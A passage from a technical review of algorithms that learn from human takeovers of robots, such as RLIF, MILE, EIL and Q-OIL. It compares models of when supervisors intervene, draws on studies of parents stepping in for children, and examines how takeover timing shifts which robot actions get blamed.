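With c = 0.5 and an even forecast, that is 0.88 × 0.69 + 0.12 × 0.07, or about 0.62. The second term covers the times when the supervisor prefers the short route and has little reason to step in.

### Replacing values with habits

The formula still contains Q, which the learner doesn't know. Korkmaz and Bıyık remove it by taking logarithms of the Boltzmann policy. The sum in the denominator is the same for every action in a state, so it cancels:

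ln π_h(a | s) − ln π_h(a′ | s) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′).

At the fork, ln 0.88 − ln 0.12 is about 2, which is the difference in value between the two routes. The learner can therefore calculate the difference in value from how often the supervisor would choose each action, without a reward function. The same substitution works for continuous actions such as steering, with probability densities in place of probabilities.

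The model makes a strong assumption about habits, because it infers that an action is bad if the supervisor rarely takes it. But people also avoid actions that are merely unfamiliar. Suppose the driver who passes the pillar on the left has steering values that vary around −0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1. If they expect the robot to steer +0.6, the difference in log-densities is 1.2² / (2 × 0.1²) = 72. Near the ledge, with the same variability, a robot that steers 0.1 too far towards the drop produces a difference of only 0.5. The true value gaps were 0.3 at the pillar and 10 near the ledge, so the model ranks the two cases in the wrong order.

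For a bell-shaped policy, MILE's gap is the squared distance between actions, scaled by how much the supervisor's steering varies. This scaling would correct the error if people were Boltzmann choosers. A Boltzmann driver would pass the pillar on the right about three-quarters as often as on the left, because the two sides are almost equally good. Near the edge, the same driver would keep their steering within a few hundredths of the best value. A driver with a fixed habit of passing on the left doesn't divide their passes this way or steer that precisely near the edge.

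### Learning the policy and the forecast together

The supervisor's policy π_h and their mental model π̂ are still unknown in the formula, so MILE represents each with a neural network. The network for π_h is also the learner's policy, π_θ, because the robot should act as the supervisor would. The second network, π̂_ξ, is used only to explain the takeovers, and Korkmaz and Bıyık discard it after training.

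For continuous actions, training minimises two losses. The first scores the predicted timing. Let ν be the log's flag for human control, and let ν̂ be the predicted probability that it equals 1:

J₁ = −average of [ν ln ν̂ + (1 − ν) ln(1 − ν̂)].

If the model predicts 0.69 and the person does step in, the loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37. If they don't, it is −ln 0.31 = 1.17. The second loss scores how well the policy reproduces the corrections:

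J₂ = −average of ln π_θ(a_h | s), over the steps with human control.

The total loss is λJ₁ + (1 − λ)J₂, with λ = 0.5. For discrete actions, there is a single loss, and "no intervention" is one more action to predict.

J₂ on its own is behavioural cloning of the corrections. J₁ adds information from the steps where nobody stepped in. On such a step, training can reduce the predicted gap by making the forecast action more probable under the learner's policy, so the learner treats that action as acceptable. It can also reduce the gap by changing the forecast to match the action the policy already makes most probable. J₁ doesn't distinguish between these two explanations. J₂ helps by tying the policy to real corrections. In the robot experiments, Korkmaz and Bıyık also started the mental model from the same three runs they had shown participants.

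Because ν is 1 throughout an intervention, the same formula, with the same cost *c*, has to cover both the decision to take over and the decision to stay in control. But picking up a controller takes effort, while someone already holding it loses little by keeping it for another second.

### How well MILE worked

Korkmaz and Bıyık first tested MILE on a lunar lander game and three tasks for a simulated robot arm: opening a drawer, inserting a peg and pressing a button. Each robot began with a mediocre policy and no expert demonstrations. After one round of training, on 15 supervised runs for the arm tasks and 5 for the lander, MILE matched or beat every other method trained on the same number of interventions. The only ties were with RLIF on the peg task and with HG-DAgger and two other imitation methods on the lander.

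In a second experiment, the methods were trained after each of 20 runs. On the drawer and peg tasks, MILE took at most 10 runs to match the success rate of the expert who supplied the corrections, and then exceeded it. When the imitation methods were also given expert demonstrations, they became competitive with MILE on the drawer task but levelled off near the expert's success rate.

These results depend on simulated supervisors that followed MILE's own model. Each took over according to the probit formula, and its forecast came from a policy cloned on 100 runs of the robot it was watching. The experiments therefore show that MILE learns well when its assumptions about the supervisor are true, but not that they are true of people. The rival methods, RLIF and HG-DAgger, also had to learn from supervisors that followed MILE's rule. Each result is an average over only three training runs.

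Korkmaz and Bıyık adjusted the takeover cost, *c*, to keep interventions below 30% of the simulated data, rather than measuring it. They also had to divide the gap by a second number, σ, because log-probabilities vary in scale between tasks. On the simulated arm tasks, *c* ranged from 60 to 150 and σ from 75 to 200. These settings give a takeover probability between 21% and 33% when the forecast action is exactly as good as the supervisor's own. On the lander, where *c* was 3 and σ was 1, the probability is about 0.1%. It is hard to interpret any of these values of *c* as the effort of using a controller.

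The evidence from people is more relevant, but there is less of it. In one trial, a person with a game controller supervised a real robot arm that had to fit an eight-sided block through a matching hole. The arm's first policy came from 120 human demonstrations and couldn't complete the task. With three supervised runs per round, MILE reached 80% success after four rounds, while the imitation methods barely improved.

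Ten people aged 20 to 28 then supervised the same task. Each supervised five runs followed by one round of training, and later ten runs with training after every second run. They could take over whenever they liked and were in control about 30–40% of the time, more than the limit set for the simulated supervisors. MILE predicted their interventions better than both a rule that always predicts no intervention and a neural network trained on earlier rounds.

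The first of those comparisons is with a rule that never predicts an intervention, so it is easy for MILE to identify more interventions than that rule does. But the rule is still right on 60–70% of steps, so MILE was doing more than guessing. The study doesn't compare MILE with RLIF's rule or with a version of MILE that has no mental model, so it is unclear whether the forecast or some other part of the model improved the predictions. Most participants rated the method's effectiveness and speed of adaptation as adequate, but a person can be satisfied with a robot whose model of their takeovers is wrong.

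The data collected by Teegavarapu and colleagues do not settle the question, because their comparison on real takeovers leaves out MILE's probit rule, which they describe as an existing model. The comparison covers RLIF's rule, random takeovers and their own rule.

### When parents take over

MILE's supervisor compares two actions at a single step. A person may instead wait to see whether the learner can manage. Parents face this choice when a child struggles with a zip or a buckle. *When Bayesians take over* (Shachnai, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) models it as a decision under uncertainty about the child's ability.

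In their model, the child succeeds in any given second with probability *p*, which the parent doesn't know. Each second the parent either waits or takes over. If the child succeeds, the parent receives r_success. Each second of waiting subtracts r_c from the parent's reward, for lost time or frustration. If the parent takes over, the task is finished and the parent receives r_takeover, which is less than r_success because the child misses the chance to learn and feel proud. The cost of stepping in is therefore the benefit the learner loses, whereas in MILE it is the supervisor's effort.

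The parent's belief about *p* is a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability. Its mean is α/(α + β), and each failure adds 1 to β. A parent who starts with α = 1 and β = 4 estimates that the child has a 20% chance of success in the next second. The estimate falls to 1/6, or about 17%, after one failure and to 10% after five.

To decide, the parent compares taking over now with waiting at least one more second. Writing *m* for the current estimate of *p*, the value of a belief is

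V(β) = max{ −r_c + m · r_success + (1 − m) · V(β + 1), r_takeover }.

Shachnai and colleagues solve this backwards from a distant moment at which they assume the parent will have taken over. Because every failure lowers *m*, the solution amounts to a simple test. The parent takes over as soon as

m · (r_success − r_takeover) < r_c,

that is, when one more second of trying costs more than the parent expects to gain from it. If this happens after t* failures, the probability of a takeover is (1 − p)^t*, the chance that the child fails that many times in a row.

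The table shows some invented cases. The child's true chance of success is 5% per second throughout, and r_takeover is 0.

| Parent | First estimate of p | r_c | r_success | Failures before taking over | Probability of a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20% | 0.09 | 1 | 7 | 0.70 |
| Less confident in the child | 12.5% | 0.09 | 1 | 4 | 0.81 |
| In a hurry | 20% | 0.15 | 1 | 2 | 0.90 |
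| Values the child's practice more | 20% | 0.09 | 2 | 18 | 0.40 |

All four parents see the same child make the same failed attempts. An algorithm given only the times when they took over might infer that the second parent had watched a less able child, or that the fourth didn't mind a badly fastened buckle.

### What parents did

The researchers tested the model with 60 parents and their four- or five-year-old children at a museum. The children had to put on hockey gear, which none of them had worn before. The task had 11 parts, such as fastening a strap on a shin guard, and the researchers counted how many the parent did for the child. They estimated the difficulty of each part from how long 20 other children took to do it alone. Before the task, half the parents read a note that described getting dressed as a way to learn life skills. The other half read that the clothes would help their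 child enjoy the museum. Afterwards, the parents rated their child's ability to put on clothes on a scale from 1 to 5.

Parents took over more when the part was harder and when they rated their child as less capable. They took over less after reading the note about learning. Difficulty increased takeovers among parents with a low opinion of their child's skill but made no clear difference among parents who were confident in their child. The note's effect followed a similar pattern, although the evidence for that interaction was weaker (p = 0.064).

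A rule based on the immediate value gap can't explain the effect of the note. The straps were the same in both groups, and the parents' skill at fastening them should have been too, so the gap between what parent and child could do was the same on average. The note changed the value that parents placed on the child doing it. This effect also has the best evidence of the three, because the researchers assigned the notes at random. *Pointing out learning opportunities reduces overparenting* (2025), which first reported the effect, used the same families as part of a larger set of experiments with 140 participants. In the paper's separate survey of 77 parents, respondents reported taking over less on tasks they saw as better learning opportunities.

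These parents held back in order to teach, and a robot's supervisor might do the same if they think the robot learns from its own attempts. An algorithm that counts every step without a takeover as approval would then treat the robot's fumbling as good behaviour. The expert in the analysis by Liu and colleagues instead teaches by taking over, so a wish to teach leads to more takeovers as the learner improves.

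The evidence on beliefs is weaker. Parents gave their ratings after the task, so having just fastened most of the straps may have led a parent to rate the child lower. The outcome was the number of parts each parent completed, so the experiment also did not test the model's most distinctive claim, that parents lower their estimate after each failure and step in when it gets too low.

Shachnai and colleagues fitted two parameters to the data, a waiting cost of 0.001 per second and an extra value of 20 for a child's own success after the learning note. They fixed r_success at 1 for the other group, so in the model the note made the child's own success 21 times as valuable. The full model reproduced the main patterns in the parents' behaviour, but versions without the skill ratings or without the differences in difficulty did not. This comparison was qualitative and used the same data as the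 fitting.

The link between ratings and beliefs is also hard to take literally. For a part that takes 20 seconds on average, a rating of 5 means a 1 in 20 chance of success per second, a rating of 4 means 1 in 400, and a rating of 3 means 1 in 8,000. At 1 in 8,000, the child would need over two hours on average to fasten a strap, which parents who give a middling score surely don't expect.

The model better describes supervisors whose learner can fail safely, because its only penalty for a failed attempt is another second of waiting. For the robot at the ledge, the first failure may carry a 100-point penalty, so the supervisor can't safely learn the robot's ability by counting falls.

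### When the forecast is wrong

Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that they assume supervisors have an accurate mental model of the robot. Their user study helped make this true, because participants saw three runs of the first policy before they began and watched the new policy after each round of training. Supervisors in other settings may know much less about the machine they are watching.

Parents misjudge what their children can do, even after years of experience with them. Shachnai, Belluck and Leonard (2025), in *Parents underestimate young children's abilities which may undermine their parenting practices*, asked 100 parents how much of various tasks their child could do alone. On average, their answers were about 20 percentage points too low, judged by what children of that age can usually do. Another 30 parents made predictions about the hockey gear and a set of puzzles, then watched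 their own child try. They also underestimated their children, although those who expected the least tended to have slower children.

Parents with a lower opinion of their child also took over more. The correlation was −0.52 for dressing, among the same 60 parents as before, and −0.28 for puzzles, among 49 others. Nearly all the children could do these tasks alone, so the studies could not have detected parents who expected too much. A supervisor who expected too much of a robot would leave it alone when it needed help.

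In the robot data of Teegavarapu and colleagues, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, judged by the study's reference values. Some people may have wrongly forecast a mistake and stepped in to prevent it. Clumsy corrections would also lower these figures, so we can't tell from them how often people forecast wrongly.

A wrong forecast can look exactly like a different takeover cost. Suppose that after retraining the ledge robot always takes the long route, but the supervisor still thinks it could take either. With c = 0.5, the supervisor takes over on 62% of visits to the fork. An algorithm that assumes an accurate forecast predicts about 27%. To explain the difference, it might infer that the supervisor dislikes the long route, even though they usually take that route when they step in. Or it might leave the routes' values unchanged and infer a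 takeover cost of −0.5, which would mean that the supervisor enjoys taking over.

The formula subtracts the forecast value and the cost of stepping in from the value of the supervisor's action, so expecting one point less from the robot has the same effect as a one-point lower cost. An observer therefore can't tell from the timing of a takeover at a single state whether the supervisor is pessimistic about the robot or doesn't mind stepping in.

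Showing the supervisor some good runs could separate the effect of the forecast from that of the cost of stepping in, because it should change the forecast without making the controller any easier to use. Among the 30 parents who watched their child work alone, 40% remarked without prompting that the child was more capable than they had realised, and 37% said they would allow more independence in future. This kind of changing belief about competence is a large part of what researchers mean by trust in a machine, and MILE's fixed cost cannot represent it.

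## Taking over when the task goes badly or stops advancing

RLIF and MILE assume that a supervisor compares actions at a single step. But someone watching a robot may care more about how the whole task is going. They may put up with odd choices as long as nothing bad comes of them, then step in when the robot gets into trouble or has achieved nothing for a while. In Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), the supervisor takes over when the robot falls below a fixed standard, and in Q-OIL, when it stops making progress.

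### A standard of "good enough"

*Learning from Interventions* (2020), by Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, introduced EIL. In the paper's model, G is the set of state-action pairs that the expert considers good enough. G has the same role as the permitted set in HG-DAgger, but it covers actions as well as states. The expert lets the robot do anything in G, even if they would have acted differently.

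The algorithm has no access to G, so it learns a cost function Q_θ(s, a), with parameters θ set by training. High costs mean bad behaviour, and the learner always picks the action with the lowest cost. The function only has to satisfy three kinds of constraint, in which a constant B marks the border of G. It doesn't have to predict future reward, unlike the Q functions of RLIF and MILE.

| Part of the log | Constraint | Penalty for breaking it |
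|---|---|---|
| Learner in control, well before a takeover | Q_θ(s, a) ≤ B | max(0, Q_θ(s, a) − B) |
| Learner in control, just before a takeover | Q_θ(s, a) > B | max(0, B − Q_θ(s, a)) |
| Expert in control | Q_θ(s, a) < Q_θ(s, a′) for every other action a′ | Sum over a′ of max(0, Q_θ(s, a) − Q_θ(s, a′)) |

Training adjusts θ to reduce the total penalty. Suppose B is 0, the value Spencer and colleagues use, and the current cost of walking along the ledge is −2. If the expert let the robot do this, there is no penalty. If the expert took over just afterwards, the penalty is 2, and training raises the cost.

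A cost function that equals B for every state and action has a total penalty of zero, even though it violates the strict inequalities and gives the learner no information. Adding a margin, so that bad steps must have a cost of at least B + 1, would fix this.

### When every action is bad

Supervisors who use a fixed standard and those who use a value gap can act differently when the robot has no good options left. Suppose the ledge robot has wandered onto loose gravel and may well slip whatever it does. The supervisor's best action is worth −50, and the robot's next action is worth −51. A supervisor who takes over only when the gap is more than 2 leaves the robot alone, because taking over would gain only 1 point, while a supervisor who takes over whenever an action is worth less than −18 steps in.

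On open ground, the disagreement can be reversed. If the robot's action is worth −9 and the supervisor's is worth −4, the gap of 5 is large enough for a takeover, but both actions are well above −18, so the supervisor with a fixed standard lets the robot continue.

The lesson an algorithm should draw from a log therefore depends on how the supervisor decides to take over. If the supervisor uses a gap, a takeover on the gravel means the robot could have done better at that step. If they use a fixed standard, the robot may have been doing the best it could, and its mistake was to walk onto the gravel. EIL can represent this second case, because every action on the gravel can score worse than B while the expert's action still scores better than the others. In a model based only on gaps, the best action always has a gap of zero, so no state is bad in itself.

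A fixed standard for value can trigger an unnecessary takeover. A value of −18 may mean that the robot is in danger or only that it has a long way to go. On a safe route of 30 steps that each subtract 1 point, the robot starts at −30, and the supervisor would take over immediately. Spencer and colleagues avoid this problem because their cost function depends on the car's immediate surroundings and steering, using features such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, the sharpness of the turn and whether the car crosses a boundary.

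### Strict, tolerant and inconsistent experts

Spencer and colleagues tested EIL on a one-tenth-scale race car. In simulation, the expert was a program with a known cost function, so they could vary how strict it was. The learner did best with an expert of intermediate strictness. The strictest expert kept the learner from making mistakes and seeing varied situations, which slowed learning and required more expert control. The most tolerant expert almost never stepped in, so the learner received neither corrections nor any sign that it was doing badly.

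On the real car, a human expert taught the learner to take a sharp right turn. HG-DAgger, which uses only the corrections, needed 223 steps of expert control to avoid collisions consistently, and EIL needed 311. But HG-DAgger's final policy swerved from side to side, scoring 0.0217 for jerky steering, compared with 0.0135 for EIL and 0.0114 for the human. Spencer and colleagues explain that HG-DAgger's data consisted largely of abrupt recoveries, while EIL also learned from the smooth driving that the expert did not interrupt.

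They also construct a case in which a learner copies every correction perfectly and still needs constant rescuing. At the ledge, such a robot would always take the short route, then step away from the edge exactly as the supervisor would. It has nothing more to learn from the corrections, but the supervisor has to step in on every run. EIL can penalize the short route itself, provided that the steps it marks as bad reach back to the fork.

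The method depends on the expert applying the same standard each time. In a driving game, Spencer and colleagues used a trained network as the expert, and it often gave very different scores to states that looked alike. EIL and HG-DAgger learned faster than DAgger at first, but the inconsistent expert limited how good they could become.

### Progress over the last few steps

A robot that stands still in a safe place is never in a bad state, and no single second of waiting is a serious mistake. Someone watching will eventually lose patience anyway. Teegavarapu and colleagues propose a rule that compares the robot's position now with its position *k* steps ago:

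P(takeover at step t) = α, if V\*(s_t) − V\*(s_{t−k}) < δ,

P(takeover at step t) = β, otherwise.

V\*(s) is the value of state *s* if the best policy acts from there on. Its change over the last *k* steps is the robot's *progress*, and δ is the least progress the supervisor accepts. α is the probability of a takeover when progress falls short of δ, and β is the probability when it doesn't. (In RLIF, β has a different meaning.)

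Suppose the ledge robot is at the fork, and the long route takes 16 steps, each of which loses 1 point. The robot waits for three steps, sets off on the long route, and later makes a turn into a patch of mud that sets it back 8 points. Nobody steps in. The table shows when each of three rules predicts a takeover. The gap rule predicts one when the value gap is more than 2, the level rule when the action is worth less than −18, and the progress rule when the robot makes less than 1 point of progress over three steps.

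| Step | Robot's next action | V\* | Value gap | Progress over three steps | Rules that predict a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wait | −16 | 1 | – | None |
| 2 | Wait | −16 | 1 | – | None |
| 3 | Wait | −16 | 1 | – | None |
| 4 | Set off | −16 | 0 | 0 | Progress |
| 5 | Walk on | −15 | 0 | 1 | None |
| 6 | Walk on | −14 | 0 | 2 | None |
| 7 | Turn into the mud | −13 | 8 | 3 | Gap, level |
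| 8 | Turn back | −20 | 0 | −5 | Level, progress |

Under the gap rule, the robot could wait at the fork forever without a takeover, because each step of waiting loses only 1 point. The progress rule predicts a takeover at step 4, just as the robot starts moving. It predicts no takeover at step 7, when the robot is about to make its worst mistake, because the previous three steps went well. At step 8 it predicts a takeover even though the robot is now doing the right thing.

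The two rules are closer than they look. When each step costs 1 point and nothing is left to chance,

progress over k steps = k − (sum of the value gaps at those k steps).

At step 8, for example, the last three gaps were 0, 0 and 8, so progress was 3 − 8 = −5. Progress over three steps is below 1 exactly when the three gaps add up to more than 2. In this example, the progress rule therefore applies the gap rule's limit of 2 points to the total of the last three gaps and ignores the current gap.

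### What eight supervisors did

Teegavarapu and colleagues based their rule on their pilot study, in which eight people supervised a simulated arm. The participants, who were familiar with controlling robots remotely, watched two camera views and could take over with a 3D mouse. The study included 24 training runs on three tasks, with about 2,000 attempts and 200,000 recorded steps. The participants were in control for about 40,000 of those steps.

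For each task, the researchers trained a reference policy and used its value functions as V\* and Q\*. The value of the arm's action relative to the best action in the same state was nearly the same whether or not people intervened. But progress was lower before takeovers than at other times for every participant and every task.

They also scored the corrections by how long the task would take to finish if the best policy took over after the person's action, relative to how long it would take after the best action. The reference policy scores 1.00 by definition. Ordinary demonstrations averaged 1.91, and corrections averaged 3.16. In 83.0% of interventions, the arm advanced more slowly than the reference policy would have, and in 30.1% it moved further from success.

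An average of 3.16 is surprisingly high for single actions. With 50 steps to go, one wasted step raises the score only to 51/50, or 1.02. Many corrections must have happened very close to the goal or set the task back a long way, unless the reference values are inaccurate in the unusual states where people take over.

The researchers compared takeover models by testing how well each predicted interventions in held-out data. *Precision* is the share of a rule's predictions that were right, and *recall* is the share of real interventions that it predicted. The random rule's precision implies that people intervened on about 8.4% of the steps in this test, and the numbers in the last two columns follow from that rate.

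| Rule | Precision | Recall | Predictions per 1,000 steps | Correct predictions per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 0.175 | 0.606 | 290 | 51 |
| Value gap | 0.114 | 0.449 | 331 | 38 |
| Random | 0.084 | 0.084 | 84 | 7 |

The progress rule found more of the interventions than the gap rule and raised fewer false alarms. But it was still wrong more than four times out of five, so an algorithm that relied on it to explain individual takeovers would often be mistaken.

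The comparison may also have favoured the progress rule. Teegavarapu and colleagues tried every window from 1 to 32 steps and a range of thresholds, and chose the combination with the best balance of precision and recall. They don't describe a similar search for the gap rule. They also call both the data used for this choice and the data used in the final test "held-out", so the two sets may have overlapped.

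### Stalls, setbacks and slow reactions

Teegavarapu and colleagues conclude that people take over when progress stalls, but their fitted rule predicts a takeover only if the value has fallen by more than 0.158 over nine steps (the best settings were k = 9 and δ = −0.158). Because δ is negative, a robot that makes no progress at all in those nine steps still passes the test.

In these tasks, the robot receives a reward of 1 for success and nothing before, and γ is 0.99, so a state *n* steps from success is worth about 0.99ⁿ. At 50 steps from success, the value is 0.61. To lose 0.158 within nine steps, the robot has to end up about 80 steps away, for instance by dropping the object it was carrying. If the robot is more than about 184 steps from success, the condition can never apply, because the state's value is already below 0.158 and can't fall by that much.

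The fitted rule thus responds to setbacks but not to a robot that hovers in place. The study's other evidence is compatible with either setbacks or stalling as the cause of takeovers. The three plotted runs include takeovers after plateaus as well as after drops, and drops alone could explain the lower average progress before takeovers. If stalling does prompt takeovers, that would fit Shachnai and colleagues' model of parents, which Teegavarapu and colleagues cite in support. In that model, each additional second without success lowers the parent's estimate of the child's ability.

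A slow reaction to a single mistake could produce the same pattern. Suppose people follow the gap rule but need nine steps to notice a mistake and move their hand. When they take over, the robot's current action may be fine, but the value has fallen over those nine steps because of the mistake. Step 8 in the example looks like this. At 20 steps per second, a common rate for simulated arms, nine steps last 0.45 seconds, which is a plausible reaction time. Pronovost and colleagues include supervisors with a reaction delay in their experiments on learning from emergency stops, although they assume in their theory that takeovers depend only on the current state and action. The comparison in the Q-OIL study does not include a gap rule with a delay.

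The study also tests only a narrow version of the gap rule. Like Q_ref in RLIF, Q\* assumes good play from the next step on. A wasted step therefore reduces the value by only 1%, because the robot is assumed to stop wasting time immediately. A person who has watched the robot fumble expects it to keep fumbling. They may compare what they could achieve by taking over with what the robot will achieve if left alone, and that gap can be large even when the next action is harmless. The study is evidence against models in which supervisors look one step ahead, but not against models in which they compare values over a longer period.

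### Instructions and reference values

Before the study, the researchers introduced participants to a protocol under which participants stepped in when they judged that the robot was failing or making insufficient progress. If participants understood this as an instruction, the finding that people respond to poor progress may partly reflect that instruction. The human expert in EIL's real-car test also had instructions, which were to take over based on collision risk and jerky steering, so a log from that test might well support a rule about jerkiness.

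The reference policy is another weak point, because V\* measures distance from success relative to one particular trained network. Teegavarapu and colleagues note that the tasks have several solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or the right. If the reference policy learned only one of them, V\* may fall when the robot switches to the other, even though a person would see nothing wrong. A person may also take over because of a clumsy movement that hardly changes V\*. People may judge progress more consistently than the low precision suggests, but by a different measure from V\*.

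### Ranking algorithms with simulated supervisors

The progress rule is mainly meant to replace people when researchers compare learning algorithms, so Teegavarapu and colleagues tested whether simulated supervisors would lead to the same conclusions as real ones. Four people supervised the training of six algorithms on two tasks, 48 runs in total. The researchers ranked the algorithms by final success rate, then repeated the comparison with simulated supervisors.

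With the progress rule, the methods ranked in the same order as with human supervisors (Spearman rank correlation of 1.0). The other rules produced different rankings. For example, the gap rule favoured HG-DAgger, and random takeovers improved the results of HIL, a reinforcement learning method that, with real supervisors, failed to learn in the time allowed.

A random ordering of six algorithms has a 1 in 720 chance of matching the human ranking, so the match is unlikely to be luck alone. But six algorithms is a small sample, and two of them are versions of Q-OIL. HIL and RLIF both failed to learn with real supervisors, so which of them came last may mean little. If two neighbours in the ranking swapped places, the correlation would drop to 0.94.

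The simulated supervisors may also have differed in how much they helped. The researchers set the random supervisor to intervene as often as people did, but for the progress rule they used α = 0.599 and β = 0.377. At those rates per step, a supervisor would take over from even a faultless robot within three steps on average. The prediction results suggest much lower rates for people. Assuming the rule's condition served as the prediction, people intervened on 17.5% of the steps where it held and on about 5% of the others.

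Teegavarapu and colleagues say they based α and β on observed intervention rates, so they may have measured those rates over longer periods than a single step. If they applied α and β at every step, the accurate ranking could be due to frequent help instead of well-timed help.

### Other evidence from people

Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, also use human data to study what prompts people to step in. In their data, people correct a robot arm by taking hold of its gripper. Wang and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the time of the correction from seven features of the arm's movement, including its distance from the goal and the efficiency of its path. The network takes the features as a sequence because the researchers assume that people respond to what the arm has done so far, not only to its latest movement.

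The timing of a correction made it easier to infer the person's goal as soon as the correction began, but it added little to more precise estimates of what the task required. This is evidence that the timing carries information, but not that people respond to progress in particular.

Wang and colleagues represent task progress by the distance from the goal, whereas the Q-OIL rule defines it as a change over several steps. Distance alone doesn't show whether the arm is advancing, because an arm near the goal can be stuck while one farther away is approaching quickly. Another of the seven features, the angle between the arm's direction and a straight line to the goal, shows whether the arm is getting closer at that moment, so a supervisor could use it to judge progress without comparing the arm's position with an earlier one.

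In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), Jiang, Sikka and colleagues asked 27 people to watch a robot explore four simulated tunnels and to help it once per tunnel by choosing a point for it to drive to. Novices said they stepped in because the robot had stalled, was going over the same ground again or had come close to an obstacle. The first two are failures to make progress, and the third is a bad state.

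This task also encouraged people to think about progress. The researchers asked them to help the robot explore efficiently and designed each run so that the robot would eventually get stuck. Nobody saw a robot advance well and then suddenly do something dangerous. The results therefore show that people step in when a robot is stuck, but not whether they care more about progress than about the robot's next action.

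### What a cleaner experiment would vary

A better test could copy the tunnel study's use of recorded robot movements, which showed every participant the same behaviour until they stepped in. In the Q-OIL study, each participant's corrections changed what the robot learned and therefore what that participant saw later. With recordings, researchers could vary the robot's next action, its recent progress and the danger of its position separately.

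The example at the fork suggests three recordings. In the first, the robot pauses for a long time in a safe place, and only the progress rule predicts a takeover. In the second, the robot advances steadily and then begins an obvious mistake, and the gap and level rules predict a takeover before the mistake has had any effect. In the third, the robot is in a bad position but is doing everything right to get out of it. The gap rule predicts no takeover, the level rule predicts one, and the progress rule predicts one if the setback was recent.

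The experiment should also assign participants to different instructions at random. Some could read that speed matters most, others that safety does, and others only that they may take over whenever they like. In the study by Shachnai and colleagues, a short note changed how often parents took over, so the wording could easily matter here too. If the progress rule predicted takeovers well only in the group told that speed matters most, its accuracy would reflect the instruction more than how people generally decide to take over.

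Participants could also rate the robot's progress as they watch, which would replace V\* with their own judgement. The researchers would then need to tune every rule with equal care and test it on people and tasks not used in the tuning. The comparison should include Korkmaz and Bıyık's rule, which accounts for what the supervisor expects the robot to do.

The recordings could include mistakes that the robot corrects almost immediately, to separate slow reactions from judgements of progress. If the robot recovers the lost progress before anyone could respond, the progress rule predicts no takeover. A supervisor who reacts late to the mistake would still take over, when the robot was no longer doing anything wrong.

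## Early and late takeovers and which steps get the blame

A supervisor may take over some time after the machine makes a mistake, or beforehand if they see the mistake coming. Most learning algorithms assign blame by counting back from the takeover, so the same mistake produces different training labels depending on when the supervisor acts.

Suppose the ledge robot is on the short route and takes 10 steps per second. It walks straight ahead for a second, then turns towards the edge at step 11. A supervisor who expects the turn might take over at step 8, which is an *anticipatory takeover*. A *reactive takeover* comes after the turn, once the person has noticed it, decided to act and moved their hand. If this takes one second, control changes at step 21.

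RLIF puts its −1 on the last step before the takeover. EIL marks the last few steps as bad, and this *blame window* is five steps long in the table.

| Supervisor | Takeover | Step with RLIF's −1 | Steps EIL marks as bad | EIL's label for the turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects the turn | Step 8 | 7 | 3–7 | None, because it never happens |
| Reacts immediately | Step 12 | 11 | 7–11 | Bad |
| Reacts after one second | Step 21 | 20 | 16–20 | Good enough |

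Both algorithms penalise the turn only if the supervisor reacts immediately. After a one-second delay, EIL treats the turn as acceptable and penalises whatever the robot did next. When the supervisor anticipates the turn, both algorithms penalise the robot for walking straight ahead, which was correct.

Takeover timing also affects a learner that only copies corrections. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) trained HG-DAgger to control a simulated humanoid, using three data sets of equal size. The learner's average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium ones and 3,343 with long ones. The expert was a program that took over once the sum of the learner's recent errors passed a set limit, and raising the limit lengthened the delay. The test therefore shows that a learner gains less from late corrections, but not how much each second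 of human reaction time lowers the reward.

### How far back a penalty reaches

RLIF can still penalise the turn after a late takeover, because the learner also avoids actions that lead to a penalty later. The −1 at step 20 comes nine steps after the turn, so its discounted value at the turn is −γ⁹, which is −0.39 if γ = 0.9 and −0.91 if γ = 0.99.

The smaller penalty is often harmless. If the turn always leads to a takeover and walking straight ahead never does, walking straight ahead is worth 0, and the learner prefers it whether the turn is worth −0.39 or −0.91.

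Discounting can change the learner's choice when the alternative also leads to takeovers. Suppose the supervisor immediately interrupts half of the robot's attempts to walk straight ahead, perhaps because the path looks narrow. Walking straight is then worth about −0.5. With γ = 0.9, the learner prefers the turn, which always leads to a takeover but only after a second, while with γ = 0.99 it prefers to walk straight.

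Delays that vary between mistakes have a similar effect. An obvious mistake that the supervisor interrupts after 5 steps has a penalty of 0.9⁴ = 0.66, while a less obvious one that they interrupt after 20 steps has a penalty of 0.9¹⁹ = 0.14. The learner therefore has a stronger incentive to avoid the obvious mistake, even if the other is more dangerous. Raising γ to 0.99 makes the penalties much closer, at 0.96 and 0.83.

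A higher γ doesn't help if the robot has returned to an ordinary state by the time the supervisor reacts. Suppose the robot stumbles on a loose stone at step 11 but is back in the middle of the path at step 12. The supervisor takes over at step 21, when the robot is walking normally. Other runs pass through the same states without a stumble, so the penalty at step 20 is averaged over both kinds of run. If one run in five includes a stumble, the average is −0.2.

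Standard reinforcement learning values an action by its immediate reward plus γ times the value of the next state. Stumbling and walking normally both put the robot in the middle of the path, so with γ = 0.9 they both have a value of −0.2 × 0.9⁹, or about −0.08. The algorithm therefore learns nothing about stumbling and discourages the robot from using a harmless stretch of path. If the state included the last second of movement, the algorithm could distinguish stumbling from normal walking.

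Pronovost and colleagues tested RLIF with a simulated supervisor who pressed an emergency stop a fixed number of steps after each mistake. The learner's success rate was 62% with no delay, between 27% and 46% with delays of 4 to 20 steps, and 1–2% with delays of 32 and 64 steps. The estimates for delays of 4 to 20 steps have margins of error of about 20 percentage points or more, too wide to show a steady decline within that range, but the drop at 32 steps is clear.

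Discounting alone is unlikely to explain this collapse. The discount factor was 0.98 or 0.99 in the two tasks with a definition of success, so more than half of the penalty would still count 32 steps earlier. A better explanation is that by then the stop occurs in states that have little to do with the mistake.

Pronovost and colleagues' own method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), succeeded in at least 99% of trials at every delay. It uses the same −1 labels as RLIF but also rewards the learner for staying close to its starting policy, which can counteract a misplaced penalty. This protection depends on a useful starting policy. RIFT barely changed the success rate of a starting policy that had been trained only to avoid takeovers and succeeded nearly half of the time.

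### Choosing the width of a blame window

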